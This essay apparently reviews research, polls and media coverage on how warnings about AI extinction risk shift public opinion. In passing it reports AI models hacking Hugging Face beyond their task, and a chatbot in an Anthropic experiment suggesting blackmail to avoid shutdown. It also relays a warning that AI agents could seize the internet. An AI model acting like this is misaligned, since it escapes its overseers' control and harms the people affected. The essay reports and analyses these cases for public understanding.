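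There is even less evidence on news outlets as messengers. An older comparison, *AI X-risk in the news*, concluded that reputable outlets changed people's estimates of extinction risk more than less trusted ones did. Yet a Fox News video and an item from *The Economist* each raised the average estimate by about 8 points, while an item in *Time* raised it by about 4, so the content and format could easily matter more than the outlet.

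A live speaker has more time to explain. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then spoke for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. Respondents' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

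The paper's more striking figure, a rise in the median from 50 to 70 percent, makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven broad ranges, so the median could jump 20 points if a few of them moved up one range.

Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the average rise was 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The newcomers also became much more confident in their estimates, which is slightly worrying, since an hour is a short time to learn enough to be sure.

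The study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93 percent of them already agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority. Some may have given higher numbers afterwards to please the speaker, who went on to co-write the paper. The talk probably moved some newcomers, but it might have much less effect on people who would never have come.

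### Does persuasion last, and does it lead to action?

All these studies measured what people thought during or immediately after the session. Other experiments suggest that much of the effect soon disappears. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which was not about AI risk, skilled human persuaders shifted opinion by 7.3 percentage points immediately after a conversation, but by only 0.4 points at a later follow-up, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect of AI persuaders was larger but also fell, from 12.9 points to 1.9.

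If the Harvard newcomers' 12-point rise faded at the same rate as the human persuaders' effect, it would shrink to less than 1 point. It may have faded less, since some of the newcomers probably took the book home.

Getting people to act on a warning is harder than getting them to believe it. *From Emotion to Expression* (2026) summarises research on frightening messages about health and other risks, which finds that people are more likely to protect themselves when a message convinces them both that the threat is serious and that they can do something about it. If they feel threatened but helpless, they may deny the danger or avoid the subject. Unlike smokers, who can quit, people cannot protect their families from a loss of control over AI by giving up ChatGPT.

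A warning about AI therefore needs to give the listener something useful to do. The Engagious script ended with six policies, including a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. Conservatives, who distrust bureaucracy, liked the specific policies better than regulation in general. But only officials can pass a policy, so a listener also needs a task of their own, such as phoning a particular senator about a particular bill before Thursday's vote.

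Stronger emotion isn't a substitute for such a task. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people received vivid, AI-written letters about climate change, personalised around family ties. The letters stirred emotions but did not increase action. Emotional messages might have more effect when they are about frontier AI risk, which is a less familiar subject, but that isn't a safe assumption.

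Researchers can measure action fairly cheaply. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants could sign a real petition with their name and email address, or give away part of their payment for taking part. They could also do a dull clicking task that earned a campaign organisation three pence a click, up to £3. Someone who clicks 100 times for a cause has shown more commitment than someone who ticks "very concerned" in a survey.

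Even when people are persuaded to act, they may not keep acting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a donation experiment with 2,888 people, some of whom talked to professional canvassers and others to an AI. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A single warning probably won't turn someone into a campaigner unless a local group then invites them to a meeting.

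### The warnings of July to September 2026

For a few weeks in 2026, people warning about AI had real incidents to describe and insiders willing to talk about them. First, in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model it called "even more capable". Break-ins reported days later involved Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. According to Veiga, Meta disclosed a similar case in early August.

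The headlines were dramatic. The word "unprecedented" in CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack* came from OpenAI, which had called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident". The Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026), a New York Times story, presented the attack as the kind of science-fiction event that AI companies had warned about. "Rogue" is fair in that the models went beyond their task, but people had reportedly disabled some of the guardrails, which readers won't learn from the headline alone.

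Some people doubted OpenAI's account. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reported calls for more transparency, while the FBI declined to comment. A company has reason to underplay a serious hack because it is embarrassing, but also to overstate it because it shows how capable the company's models are.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September. He estimated a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade, and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Another former Anthropic safety researcher spoke publicly that week. On 12 September Dario Amodei said that the industry needed to slow down. According to Veiga, he warned that large numbers of AI agents acting together could seize control of the internet within six to twelve months unless companies put more work into safeguards.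 Landymore reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed his call for cooperation on a slowdown. The next day President Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development, though he accepted some regulation.

Coxon is in some ways a better messenger than Amodei because he gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable AI companies, which makes his warning hard to dismiss as marketing. But his 10 percent figure is still one person's estimate, and resigning doesn't make it more accurate.

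### Did the warnings change public opinion?

The best comparison uses the same question from the same pollster before and after the events. In April 2025, March 2026 and late September, Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or good in people's daily lives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares concern about human extinction in 2023 and September 2026.

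| Answer | Earlier polls | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% in April 2025; 55% in March 2026 | 53% |
| More good than harm in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 38% in April 2025; 34% in March 2026 | 34% |
| Liberals concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% |
| Conservatives concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% |

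Quinnipiac's figure for harm fell by two points after a summer of hacks and warnings. The margins of error in the two polls were 3.3 and 3.5 points, which gives the change a margin of

√(3.3² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.8 points.

The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. Cutting the margin of error on that change to 2 points either way would take about 4,800 people in each poll, or more if the responses were weighted.

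The 11-point rise between April 2025 and March 2026 is much clearer, and it came before any of the summer's incidents. Over the same period, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 percent. Ordinary experience and news about work may have made people view AI less favorably more than the later hacks did.

The question about daily life was also a poor test of the warnings, because a nurse horrified by the Hugging Face story could still expect AI to save her an hour of paperwork. Quinnipiac's 73 percent figure on human survival would have been a better measure, but the March release has no equivalent to compare it with.

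YouGov found rising concern about AI in both the United States and Britain. Its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, reports that 53 percent of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry grew after the September warnings.

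In the three-year comparison, concern about extinction grew only among liberals, who had been slightly less worried than conservatives in 2023. This fits what Engagious found about conservatives' reaction to the executives. But a lot happened in those three years, including a change of president and the spread of chatbots into ordinary life, so the 19-point rise since 2023 can't show what people learned in September 2026.

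Even a sudden rise in mid-September would have several possible causes. Coxon, Amodei and Trump all made news within a week, and the midterm campaign was under way. We also have no similar country where nobody heard the warnings, so we can't know how opinion would have changed without them. A pollster could learn more by interviewing the same people again, or by describing the hack to a random half of the sample before asking everyone how worried they were.

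Support for some views also had little room to grow. In a YouGov (2026) survey from 31 March to 2 April, 75 percent of Americans already wanted more regulation of AI. If the summer's incidents mainly made those people surer of their opinion, the change would not show up in most polls.

The Politico poll that Landymore describes found that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" chance of AI destroying humanity, and 17 percent were "almost certain" that it could. Landymore's headline overstates this by calling the majority "terrified", since people can think a danger moderately likely without being terrified of it. Forty-eight percent supported a pause, so some of the people who saw at least a moderate chance of destruction did not support one. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* similarly reports that half of Britons use AI every week despite their concerns.

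### What do news, books and video add?

A warning can only persuade people who hear it. Most participants in the August dial tests knew nothing about the Hugging Face hack, weeks after it made headlines. That may help explain why the hack barely affected the issues people named to Gallup.

Earlier news coverage had the same weakness. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 pause letter and extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. This suggests that statements by famous scientists made few people curious about policy, although people can read an article without searching for more.

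Books and long scenarios have room for the explanation that a headline leaves out, but they also tend to make very confident claims. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) criticises both *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for presenting disaster as almost certain, and argues that both depend on the old chain of reasoning from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. Bold claims attract readers, but a predicted date can pass without a disaster. Progress has been very fast but slower than *AI 2027* predicted, and a reader who remembers only the year in the title may eventually decide the whole argument was wrong.

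Video reaches far more people. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid another creator to make received 1.6 million. An episode of the popular science channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects, and an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required participating creators to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society.

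Views don't measure persuasion, and creators can get more of them by being less accurate. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and the video got 10 million views. The word came from a detail buried in Anthropic's paper, but someone who scrolls past that title could easily conclude that a chatbot has tried to kill a real person.

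Paying for videos can also reduce trust. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, says he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the worried view seriously. His honesty probably makes him more credible to his viewers, but it also makes the arrangement easy to mock. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, already blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology.

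### Should campaigners lead with jobs and children?

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children rather than extinction. They expect this to make AI a more important political issue and create public demand for laws that would reduce the larger risks too.

Engagious's July groups make this more plausible, because participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Some of those policies, such as government testing and mandatory reporting of dangerous incidents, would help with frontier AI risk. If a mother supports incident reporting because she worries about her son's chatbot, her call to a senator counts as much as a call from someone who fears a catastrophe.

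But the policies people want for jobs and children often do little to prevent loss of control. Retraining schemes and age limits for chatbots wouldn't have stopped a model in internal testing from attacking Hugging Face. A politician could pass both, tell voters the AI problem was solved, and leave frontier development unregulated. Worry about jobs may not even lead to political action. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

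Vivid stories can also mislead people about risk. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and they recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". A true story about one child can leave parents with a badly mistaken idea of the risk to their own. If the movement misleads people like this often, they will have less reason to trust its judgement about an unprecedented danger.

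Members may also feel misled about what they joined. Suppose Priya gives $50 to a group that promises to protect children from chatbots, but the group spends the money on a campaign to ban superintelligence. Even if she would have supported the ban, she may not trust the group again. The group could avoid this by telling her about both aims at the start.

Security has an advantage over jobs and children as a campaign topic, because AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks are themselves frontier AI risks. In the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about weapons did better than those about extinction, and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. But the audience may conclude that America must build stronger AI before China does. In the Engagious groups, some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself, but most of them favoured a binding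 international agreement.

The order Engagious suggests seems sensible. It starts with problems people already know, then tells the story of the hack, and only then raises catastrophe and the laws that might prevent it. An honest speaker would add that people had disabled some of the guardrails and that nobody knows the odds of something worse. That may make the warning less persuasive at first, but listeners won't feel misled when an opponent brings up the same facts.
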